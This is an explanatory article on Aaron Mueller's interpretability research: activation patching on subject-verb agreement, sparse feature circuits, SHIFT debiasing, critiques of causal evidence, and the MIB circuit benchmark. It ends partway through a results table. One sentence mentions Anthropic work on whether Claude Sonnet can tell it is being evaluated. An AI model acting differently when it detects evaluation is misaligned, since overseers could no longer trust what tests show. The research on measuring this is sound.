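# Aaron Mueller on testing whether interpretability methods work

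## How Mueller's tests developed, from the 2021 agreement study to sparse feature circuits

Aaron Mueller is an assistant professor of computer science at Boston University who studies how language models work internally and how to control them precisely. According to a speaker notice from UMass Amherst's *Machine Learning and Friends Lunch*, he earned his PhD at Johns Hopkins University, held a postdoctoral fellowship at Northeastern University and the Technion, and regularly helps organise BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural language models.

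Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output. Language models learn from text, and no programmer writes down the rules they end up following, so researchers have to study the finished model to explain it. They have built many methods for this, which produce diagrams, lists of components and labels. These explanations often look plausible but can be wrong. Much of Mueller's work, most of it with collaborators, concerns how to tell when they are wrong. It began with a 2021 study of agreement, a narrow point of English grammar.

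### The basic terms, in one example

A present-tense English verb agrees with its subject, as in "The manager is" and "The managers are". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and after "The manager", a competent model gives "is" a much higher probability than "are". Which parts of the model cause this preference?

For each word, the model computes a hidden vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates it in each layer. Within a layer, attention heads move information between word positions, for instance from "manager" to the verb's position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. The model adds both outputs to a running total called the residual stream. A neuron here means a single dimension of any of these vectors.

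To test whether a neuron matters for agreement, researchers need a counterfactual input: a changed version of the sentence, usually one with a different correct answer. "The managers" will do. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the standard procedure, activation patching, with this same pair. The researcher runs the model on "The managers" and records the neuron's value. Next comes a run on "The manager", to see how far the output favours "is". Then the researcher runs "The manager" once more, with that one neuron overwritten by the value from "The managers". The change in the output is the neuron's indirect effect. Let $m$ be the output measure, such as $\log p(\text{are}) - \log p(\text{is})$, let $x$ be the original input and let $x'$ be the counterfactual one. The indirect effect of a component $a$ is then

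$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(x \mid \text{do}(a = a_{x'})\big) - m(x),$$

where "do" marks a value that the researcher imposes. An effect near zero means that swapping this neuron alone leaves the choice of verb as it was. A large effect marks the neuron as a mediator, a unit through which the input (here, the number of the subject) affects the output. Attention heads can be mediators too, and so can directions that cut across many neurons.

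A circuit is a graph of such mediators. It represents the part of the model's computation that the researcher thinks carries out the task. For example, it might include some components that respond to the plural "-s" on "managers", an attention head that passes this information on, and other components that raise the probability of "are".

Single neurons make awkward building blocks for a circuit, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers different blocks. It is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rebuild hidden vectors from a few active features out of many. It writes a hidden vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

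$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}.$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature on this input, which is zero for most features. The term $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the part of the vector that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Ideally, the vector at "managers" splits into something like a plural-noun feature and an occupation feature.

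### The 2021 agreement study

By 2021 researchers knew that language models usually get subject-verb agreement right, even in hard sentences, but had little idea how transformers did it. The usual tool was the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the hidden vectors. A probe can show that a vector contains the subject's number but not that the model uses it, and the probe may have learned the task itself. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021) instead used activation patching, following a 2020 study of gender bias by Jesse Vig and colleagues.

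They examined five sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, from a 6-layer version to a 48-layer one. For comparison they added Transformer-XL, which handles longer contexts, and XLNet, whose training presents the words of a text in many different orders. Templates supplied 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. With the manager as subject they look like this:

| Structure | Example | Between subject and verb |
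|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The manager *confuses* | nothing |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the manager *likes* | nothing |
| Across one adverb | The manager gently *admires* | one adverb |
| Across two adverbs | The manager openly and deliberately *avoids* | two adverbs and "and" |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The manager behind the cars *approves* | a phrase with another noun |
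| Across a relative clause | The manager that the parents love *confuses* | a clause with another noun and verb |

The study's basic quantity, $y$, is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. For "The manager" it is $y = p(\text{are})/p(\text{is})$, which should be small. The total effect measures how much this ratio changes when the subject changes number and everything else stays:

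$$\text{TE} = \frac{y(\text{The managers})}{y(\text{The manager})} - 1.$$

The ratio keeps "are" on top throughout, so it should be large for "The managers". Suppose it is 0.02 for the singular and 40 for the plural. The total effect is then 1,999. The indirect effect of a neuron $z$ has the same form, but the input remains "The manager" and only $z$ takes its plural value:

$$\text{IE}(z) = \frac{y(\text{The manager},\ z\text{ from "The managers"})}{y(\text{The manager})} - 1.$$

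If patching one neuron raises the ratio from 0.02 to 0.03, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.5. (This is a relative change, whereas the formula given earlier is a difference.) The authors averaged both quantities over prompts and verbs.

When the subject and verb were adjacent, total effects in GPT-2 ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000, compared with less than 250 for gender bias in the earlier study. With random weights, they were close to zero. The authors had expected larger models to show larger effects because they choose the correct verb form more often, but effects did not increase steadily with size. The two smallest models had the largest effects when adverbs came between the subject and verb, and the medium model usually had the largest when another noun did. A model can choose the correct form more often while favoring it by a smaller margin.

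For the study's main result, the authors averaged the indirect effects of the 5% of neurons with the largest effects in each layer, then plotted these averages from the bottom layer to the top. When the verb directly followed its subject, the curve kept rising towards the top. When anything came between them, even one adverb, it peaked at the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to zero at the end. The authors interpreted the two curves as two mechanisms, one for adjacent words and one for separated ones. Transformer-XL showed the same split, but XLNet showed a single curve for all structures, which the authors tentatively attributed to its shuffled training. A year later, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, found two such curves again across languages, in both monolingual and multilingual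 models.

The authors also tested whether similar sentences use the same neurons. They scored the grammatical similarity of the structures, using features such as distance and the presence of a relative clause, and compared those scores with the overlap between the top neurons. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24, the two patterns looked much alike. This evidence is weaker than the curves, because the authors displayed the layer that fitted best in each model. They had also raised the weight of distance in their scores because the first version made some pairs of structures look more similar than a person would judge them. XLNet's results also fitted poorly, because one shared mechanism should produce high overlap everywhere and its overlap was low.

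The word "mechanism" calls for caution for other reasons too. Finlayson and colleagues patched neurons one at a time and did not trace how they affected one another. When they patched attention heads, they found positive and negative effects that mostly cancelled out and may have been just noise. Yet some component has to carry the subject's number to the verb. In a different model, Pythia-1B, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) attributes this to a single attention head, in a circuit with 18 neurons.

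The 2021 paper studied one behaviour, in English, with one family of methods. It compared models and sentences but not methods, so it can't show whether patching neurons explains agreement better than another technique would. That kind of comparison came only with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025.

### From neurons to sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) released *Sparse Feature Circuits* as a preprint in March, with Mueller as last author. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added a second, larger model and a control with randomly chosen features in the version published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They began the work because they were frustrated with results like those of 2021. The slides for their ICLR talk show a neuron-level circuit followed by the words "Now what?", since knowing that a certain neuron in layer 21 matters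 does not tell anyone what it stands for.

The method begins by splitting activations into SAE features, using a separate autoencoder for each attention output, MLP output and residual-stream vector. The authors trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a very small research model, with 64 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, and used ready-made ones for Google's Gemma-2-2B. They kept the error term $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ as its own node, so that the features and errors together still add up to exactly the original model.

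Next, the method estimates each node's indirect effect. Exact patching needs a separate run for every feature, which is hopeless with this many. A shortcut multiplies the gradient of $m$ (how fast the output measure changes as the feature changes) by the difference between the feature's values on the two inputs:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{x'} - a_x).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are then enough to estimate the effects of all nodes at once. The estimates are too low in the earliest layers, so the authors averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values, a technique called integrated gradients that takes more computation. They kept every node whose estimated effect, positive or negative, exceeded a threshold, and selected the connections between nodes in the same way. A lower threshold gives a bigger circuit.

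What remains is to check the circuit $C$ on sentences that played no part in finding it. The authors set every node outside $C$ to its average over the dataset, which erases whether this particular subject was "manager" or "managers", and measured how much of the behaviour survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node averaged out. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full effect. To measure completeness, they applied the same formula to everything except the circuit. That score should be 0, since any remaining effect is behaviour the circuit missed.

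The tests used four agreement structures adapted from the 2021 dataset. About 100 feature nodes recovered most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Recovering half of it with neurons took roughly 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Removing a few feature nodes destroyed agreement, while getting the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds or thousands. Crowdworkers also rated the Pythia features as clearly easier to interpret than neurons.

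These numbers make the features look somewhat better than they are. Each error node counts as one node even though it is a whole vector, and removing the residual-stream errors severely reduced performance. The evaluation also excluded the first third of each circuit, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

The choice of neurons also mattered. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the agreement test on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using neurons from inside the MLP, before its final projection, instead of from its output as earlier work had done. That change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating effects as well, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, on a par with SAE features. So much of the large gap between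 neurons and SAE features in 2024 came from which neurons were used and how their effects were estimated. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably full circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret.

The feature circuits are readable. For sentences like "The manager that the parents like", some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote the matching verb forms. Others mark the end of the relative clause, and number information reaches the verb through them. Gemma also has features that stay active for the length of a noun phrase and track its number. The circuit is largely the same as the one for prepositional phrases and overlaps less with those for adjacent subjects and verbs, consistent with the 2021 split. But the circuits were kept small to make labelling manageable, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each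 had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it accounted for about a fifth of the model's behaviour.

Marks and colleagues also automated the search and generated circuits for thousands of behaviours. One of these behaviours was continuing a numbered list, which Mueller later re-examined. They described evaluating these circuits as an open problem.

### SHIFT: putting the labels to use

A diagram can look sensible and be wrong without anyone noticing, so SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) tested the authors' interpretations of the features by applying them to a classifier that had learned the wrong cue. The authors trained classifiers on top of both models to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Gender therefore predicted the label as well as profession did. They then tested the classifiers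 on a balanced set, with men and women in both jobs.

The researchers computed a feature circuit for each classifier, examined each feature in it, and removed those they judged irrelevant to profession. They removed 55 of 67 features in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. They could then retrain the classifier's last step on the same skewed data. The table gives percentages on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the output matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst" is the accuracy on profession in the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

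| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
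| Neurons picked with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features picked with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After retraining, both classifiers matched one trained on balanced data, even though SHIFT uses no balanced data. A rival method, concept bottleneck probing, gives a classifier only the similarity between the model's representation and each concept in a chosen list. On Gemma, concept bottleneck probing did better than SHIFT without retraining and not much worse than SHIFT with retraining. The researchers gave up on a neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret hardly any of the neurons. Even neurons picked with the help of the balanced labels did poorly, because the neurons most involved in gender also helped with profession.

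Someone who labels a feature "female-associated language" and judges it irrelevant to the job is predicting that, without it, the classifier will depend less on gender and still recognise nurses. Results on the balanced set could have proved that prediction wrong. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the effect depended on which features were removed, and people chose those by reading them. A circuit diagram does not involve such a prediction until someone acts on it.

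*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the dataset is too simple to validate the method. In Pythia, removing only the 10 relevant features found right after the embedding, the step that turns each word into a vector before any layer processes it, gave 85.6% accuracy on profession, against 88.5% for removing all 55. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training on what was left, without autoencoders, gave 93.7%. The post does not call SHIFT a bad method, but says it should be shown to beat simpler tools on concepts that no word list can capture, such as deception.

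That objection removes most of the argument that this task needs SAEs. In principle, SAEs still have one advantage, since a person reading through a circuit might find a cue nobody had thought of, whereas someone who deletes "she" and "Mrs" must already suspect gender. Bias in Bios could not test this because everyone involved knew what the unwanted cue was. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) later reduced bias in the larger Gemma-2-9B by removing SAE features, without harming the model's recognition of demographic groups. The best way to choose the features differed between kinds of bias.

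## What should count as evidence that an explanation is right

SHIFT tested people's interpretations of features by acting on them. Most circuit research relies on a simpler test, which counts a component as a cause if patching it changes the output. In his solo paper *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller argues that interventions give more faithful evidence than correlations but mislead in predictable ways. His criticism also applies to his own earlier work, since the 2021 agreement study patched neurons one at a time.

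The inference comes from the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause is present and would not have happened without it. Patching applies the same idea to the components of a network.

### Redundant causes

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks arrive together and the bottle breaks. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, so the breaking depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

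The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose an output $y$ is 1 if component A or component B is on, and 0 if both are off. On the input under study, both are on. The indirect effects of switching them off are

$$\text{IE}(A) = 1 - 1 = 0, \qquad \text{IE}(B) = 1 - 1 = 0, \qquad \text{IE}(A \text{ and } B) = 0 - 1 = -1.$$

A search that patches one component at a time scores both at zero and discards the only two causes there are.

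Mueller argues that the problem survives in a weaker form even if effects in real networks are graded, so that each component shows at least some effect. Suppose the output follows an S-shaped curve, $y = 1/(1 + e^{-(8A + 8B - 4)})$. With both components on, $y$ is above 0.999. Switching off one lowers it by about 0.018, while switching off both lowers it by about 0.98. An effect of 0.018 could easily fall below the threshold for including a component in a circuit.

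A related problem, preemption, arises when one component is a backup for another. Researchers have found attention heads that start to matter only after someone removes a different head. Mueller says that a search would find the first head and miss its backup. That is true only if the backup compensates for just part of the loss. If it compensated fully, removing the first head would not change the output, and the search would miss both.

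How often this happens is unclear. Preemption does occur in language models, and researchers can often prune a network heavily without much loss, which suggests a lot of redundancy. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in a network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. He still considers it a problem to miss a few causes, because some kinds of behaviour may be stored more redundantly than others, and a search would consistently miss those kinds.

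Testing every combination of components is impossible, so Mueller recommends more practical measures. One is to remove a component when it is active and also activate it when it is not. In the example above, starting with both components off and switching on A changes $y$ from 0 to 1, which shows that A is a cause. If the output needed both A and B, only removal would show that each is a cause. He also recommends using more varied data. A feature for geographical terms and one for political terms may both promote country names and look redundant on a narrow set of questions, but a wider set can distinguish them. For methods that search over groups of components, he proposes starting with toy models that have redundancy built in, where the right answer is known.

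### Chains of causes

The second problem, which concerns diagrams with arrows, is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. It can hold at every step of a chain but not between the chain's two ends. Mueller explains this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and lives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

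A simple arithmetic example has the same structure. Let $B = A$ and $C = B - A$. Raising $A$ by 1 raises $B$ by 1, and raising $B$ by 1 while holding $A$ fixed raises $C$ by 1. But raising $A$ and letting $B$ follow leaves $C$ at 0, because the direct effect of $A$ on $C$ cancels its effect through $B$. Similarly, the boulder both threatens the hiker and makes the hiker duck.

Mueller takes two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that dependence passes along the chain. $A$ must be able to bring about every value that $B$ can take, and every route from $A$ to $C$ must go through $B$. Single neurons are unlikely to meet either condition. Many other neurons also affect $B$, and many routes from $A$ to $C$ bypass it. With three layers of 1,000 neurons between $A$ and $C$, there are a billion routes. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is the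 required kind of bottleneck, but it holds so much information that it is hard to interpret.

If every node in a circuit must affect the final output, the circuit can leave out the steps that explain how its more abstract features arise. But requiring only that each node affect some later node may make the circuit too large to understand.

Mueller illustrates the first danger with the circuit for continuing a numbered list in Pythia-70M, from the sparse feature circuits work. The circuit combined a mechanism that promotes the next item in a sequence with one that copies earlier items from the same list. The key succession feature, in the attention output of layer 3, had no incoming connections, so the circuit did not show how the model computed that feature.

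Mueller ran the same method again, this time targeting the activation of the succession feature instead of the probability of the next word. The new circuit filled in the missing steps. Features in the first layer detect particular numbers, those in the next layer detect sequences of numbers in any order, and those in the layer after that detect increasing sequences. A parallel chain begins with features for all commas and narrows to commas inside lists of numbers. He concluded that the layer-3 feature does track succession, but mainly for numbers.

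The rerun also picked up features for numbered citations, which were common in that dataset. These features may reflect the data more than how the model counts. To filter out such features, Mueller recommends finding circuits on diverse data and then testing them on held-out data that differs in controlled ways. For example, one could find the circuit on numbered lists and test it on numbers in ordinary prose. He reports no such test, and he labelled the features by hand, so the new circuit is only a plausible account of one feature in a very small model. But it does show that the first circuit left out steps that the same method could find.

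Mueller still supports using the counterfactual theory. Researchers can set any value in a network and run it again, whereas nobody can rerun events in medicine or history with one cause removed. Older theories that equate causation with regular association would wrongly count many things as causes. He advises reading each arrow as a claim about only the two nodes it connects, unless there is a bottleneck between more distant nodes.

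### Choosing what to patch

Patching can only test the units a researcher chooses to patch. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) organised their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, around that choice, and revised it for the journal *Computational Linguistics* (2026). They complain that most studies devise their own evaluation and compare a new method only with others that use the same kind of unit, so a paper on neurons cannot show whether attention heads would have explained more.

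The preprint named five properties to measure in a circuit: faithfulness, generalization, completeness, minimality and interpretability. It also warned that researchers used "faithfulness" in two conflicting senses. Some wanted a circuit to reproduce everything the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance, while others wanted only the parts that help. The published version gives criteria for mediators of every kind, starting from four:

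- **Sparsity:** the explanation uses as little of the model as possible.
- **Generality:** it covers a wide range of data.
- **Selectivity:** it captures the behaviour in question and little else.
- **Faithfulness:** it stays true to what the original model does.

No unit does best on all four, and the researcher's goal adds further demands. Someone who wants to explain a behaviour also needs units that people can understand. Someone testing a hypothesis needs the model to respond to interventions as the hypothesis predicts. Researchers usually measure this with interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often swapping a feature in the model changes the output as swapping the matching variable in the hypothesised algorithm would. The main test for editing a model is how well the edit works. Sparsity and generality still matter, because retraining every parameter might achieve the edit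 but damage other abilities.

| Unit | Advantages | Drawbacks | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer or block | Few to search, broad in scope | Mixes many concepts | Locating or editing a behaviour |
| Neuron or attention head | Part of the model itself, easy to list | Often responds to unrelated things | Locating or editing a behaviour |
| Single direction, such as an SAE feature | More selective, easier to interpret | Needs extra training and may not match the model's own computation | Explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis |
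| Subspace of several directions | Can capture a concept spread over many neurons | Needs a hypothesis and closely matched inputs | Checking a hypothesis |

The trade-off is clearest when a researcher intervenes on a whole layer. Replacing the layer's entire output with its values from another input makes the model give that other input's answer, so the intervention has a huge effect but explains almost nothing.

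Distributed alignment search (DAS), a commonly used supervised method, learns the directions in a hidden vector that match a chosen causal variable. It can only look for variables that someone has thought of, and when it fails, it doesn't show what was wrong with the hypothesis. The survey gives the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that it tracked black and white pieces, but later work found that it tracks "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", which swap at every turn. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require researchers to guess the variables first, but nobody knows what the true features are, so researchers fall back on checking how well the autoencoder rebuilds the vector.

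Mueller and colleagues admit that the available measurements don't yet cover all their criteria. Researchers often measure faithfulness and increasingly measure sparsity, but they rarely measure generality, and they tend to assume that selectivity will follow from the other two. There may be no reliable way to measure how understandable a unit is. Even MIB, the 2025 benchmark that Mueller led, scores only faithfulness and sparsity.

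The preprint listed completeness as a criterion, but the published version leaves it out of its four general criteria, even though it is the one that would catch the redundant causes described above. Suppose the output is on if A or B is on. A circuit with only A keeps the output on, so it is perfectly faithful, and it is sparser than a circuit with both. It is therefore the better explanation by faithfulness and sparsity, even though it leaves out a real cause. The completeness test from *Sparse Feature Circuits* would reveal the omission because it runs everything outside the circuit. That includes B, which keeps the output on, so the circuit scores 1 where a complete circuit would score 0.

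### Usefulness, chance and matching claims to evidence

Other researchers would judge explanations by what people can do with them. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that his team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and tracks progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still leaves room for curiosity-driven work, but recommends limiting the time spent on it and validating the result with a proxy task. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on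 whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

Mueller's joint work partly meets this standard. SHIFT used a practical task to test labels, and the survey judges model editing by how well the edit works. The Alignment Forum post that criticised SHIFT made much the same demand as Nanda's team, that the method beat simpler tools. But the two standards can give different answers. The survey cites a 2023 study in which Peter Hase and colleagues found that the places where patching locates a fact in a model are not always the best places to edit that fact. A pragmatist would count this against patching as a guide to editing. Mueller suggested in 2024 that missed causes might be part of the reason, which would call for better causal analysis. He also wants to know whether the explanation behind an edit is right, which the edit's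 success does not show.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues worry about findings that arise by chance. Their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), is named after a neuroscience study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives.

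Some of Mueller's joint studies already include controls of this kind. The 2021 study measured total effects in networks with random weights, and SHIFT included a control that removed random features. The held-out tests he calls for also guard against chance findings. But his 2024 paper is mostly about causes that a search misses, while Méloux and colleagues are concerned with causes that a search reports wrongly. Fixing one problem can worsen the other. If a search over 600,000 features wrongly accepts one candidate in 10,000, it will return about 60 false findings. If it tests every pair of features to catch redundant causes, the same error rate gives about 18 million. A search over combinations therefore needs much stricter tests than a search over single components.

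The third standard comes partly from Mueller himself. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to match each claim to the kind of evidence it needs. They use the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

1. **Association:** some activations predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the model uses those activations to refuse.
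2. **Intervention:** changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows an effect under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.
3. **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse. This supports a claim about that run of the model and no others.

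Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. By this standard, many common claims go too far. An SAE's low reconstruction error shows that its features describe the vectors well, but not that they are the only features that would do so. Researchers also often have a language model label a feature, then check whether the label predicts when the feature is active. This test provides evidence only of association. Joshi and colleagues note that such labels can score highly even on random structure, and Méloux raises the same concern.

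They also require identifiability, which means that the evidence has to rule out rival answers to the question. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can show whether a feature stands for one or the other. More examples of the same kind will not help, so the researcher needs cases where one changes and the other stays the same. This requirement gives a more exact reason for the controlled variation that Mueller recommended in 2024.

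The two papers are harder to reconcile on counterfactuals. In 2024 Mueller wrote that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers control every value. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They disagree partly because they use the term differently. The 2024 paper uses "counterfactual" for any activation a component would not naturally take on a given input, so ordinary patching qualifies. The 2026 paper places the average effect of patching over a set of prompts on the second rung, and reserves "counterfactual" for what an unobserved intervention would have done on a particular prompt.

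Joshi and colleagues see their approach as a complement to the pragmatic one, because a method can succeed on a proxy task and fail elsewhere. They cite a case where a classifier accurately detected a concept in a model's activations, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. They argue that causal analysis can specify when success on a proxy should carry over. They also argue that the usual evidence for a circuit shows only that a chosen ablation changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, not that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour could be located.

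## How MIB compares methods for finding circuits

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as a common standard to replace the evaluations that each study devised for itself. They describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field", so their choice of tasks and scores is part of their argument.

### Tasks, models and rules

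MIB has two tracks, which use the same four tasks. The circuit localization track compares methods for finding the components and connections that carry out a task. The causal variable track compares methods, such as SAEs and DAS, for finding a particular concept inside a hidden vector. Researchers had already studied two of the tasks heavily, and MIB includes the other two because researchers had not studied them as much.

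| Task | Example | Prompts in each test set |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" (Mary) | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 1,000 for addition, 1,000 for subtraction |
| Multiple-choice questions (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four colours to choose from | 50 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | A school science question with four choices, such as which gas plants take in | 1,188 easy, 586 hard |

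An MCQA prompt already contains the answer, so the task isolates the skill of picking the right letter. ARC has the same format but also requires knowledge.

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual input, so everyone patches in the same values. For the sentence about Mary and John, a suitable counterfactual has Mary giving the apple, which makes "John" the right answer. Researchers can tune their methods on public data, then upload their circuits to a leaderboard, which computes the official scores on a private test set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that do not occur in the public training and test data.

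### Why there are two scores

MIB scores a single circuit with the faithfulness formula from *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

MIB sets everything outside the circuit $C$ to its counterfactual value rather than its average. Here $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every connection patched. The measure $m$ is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the original right answer minus its score for the counterfactual's right answer. Suppose the full model favours "Mary" by 3 logits and the fully patched one favours "John" by 3. A circuit that favours "Mary" by 1.5 then has a faithfulness of $(1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.75$.

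This formula rates a single circuit, but a method usually ranks all the connections in a model, and a researcher can use that ranking to build a circuit of any size. To compare methods, MIB therefore tests circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the connections, and plots faithfulness against size.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Models contain components that work against the right answer, and a circuit without them favours that answer more strongly than the model itself does. That is welcome if the goal is to find the parts that make the model perform well, but a flaw if the goal is to explain everything the model does. The 2024 survey had complained that researchers used "faithfulness" for both. MIB separates them into the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD):

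$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the connections. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best.

As an invented example, take circuits of size 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 with faithfulness 0, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.0. The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average height at its two ends:

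| Interval | Width | Average faithfulness | Adds to CPR | Average distance from 1 | Adds to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1 | | **1.07** | | **0.25** |

If the value of 1.4 were 1.0 instead, CPR would get worse, falling to 0.91, but CMD would improve, falling to 0.09.

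Half of the range of circuit sizes lies between 0.5 and 1, and only a tenth lies below 0.1. Small circuits therefore contribute little to either score, even though they are the ones people can hope to understand.

### What the comparison found

The most direct method, exact patching, runs the model once for every connection, with only that connection patched. Attribution patching, which *Sparse Feature Circuits* used, estimates the effects of all these patches at once from gradients. MIB also tests two versions of attribution patching that use integrated gradients. One moves the input embeddings step by step from the counterfactual to the original, and the other moves the internal activations. Mask learning gives every connection an adjustable weight, then trains the weights to preserve the model's behaviour with as few connections as possible.

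Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so MIB adds a fifth model, from InterpBench, that was trained to contain a known circuit. For this model, the score is AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random connection in the true circuit above a random one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

| Method | CMD, Qwen on IOI | CPR, Qwen on IOI | AUROC, known circuit |
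|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.72 | – | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.49 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.01 | 1.63 | 0.81 |

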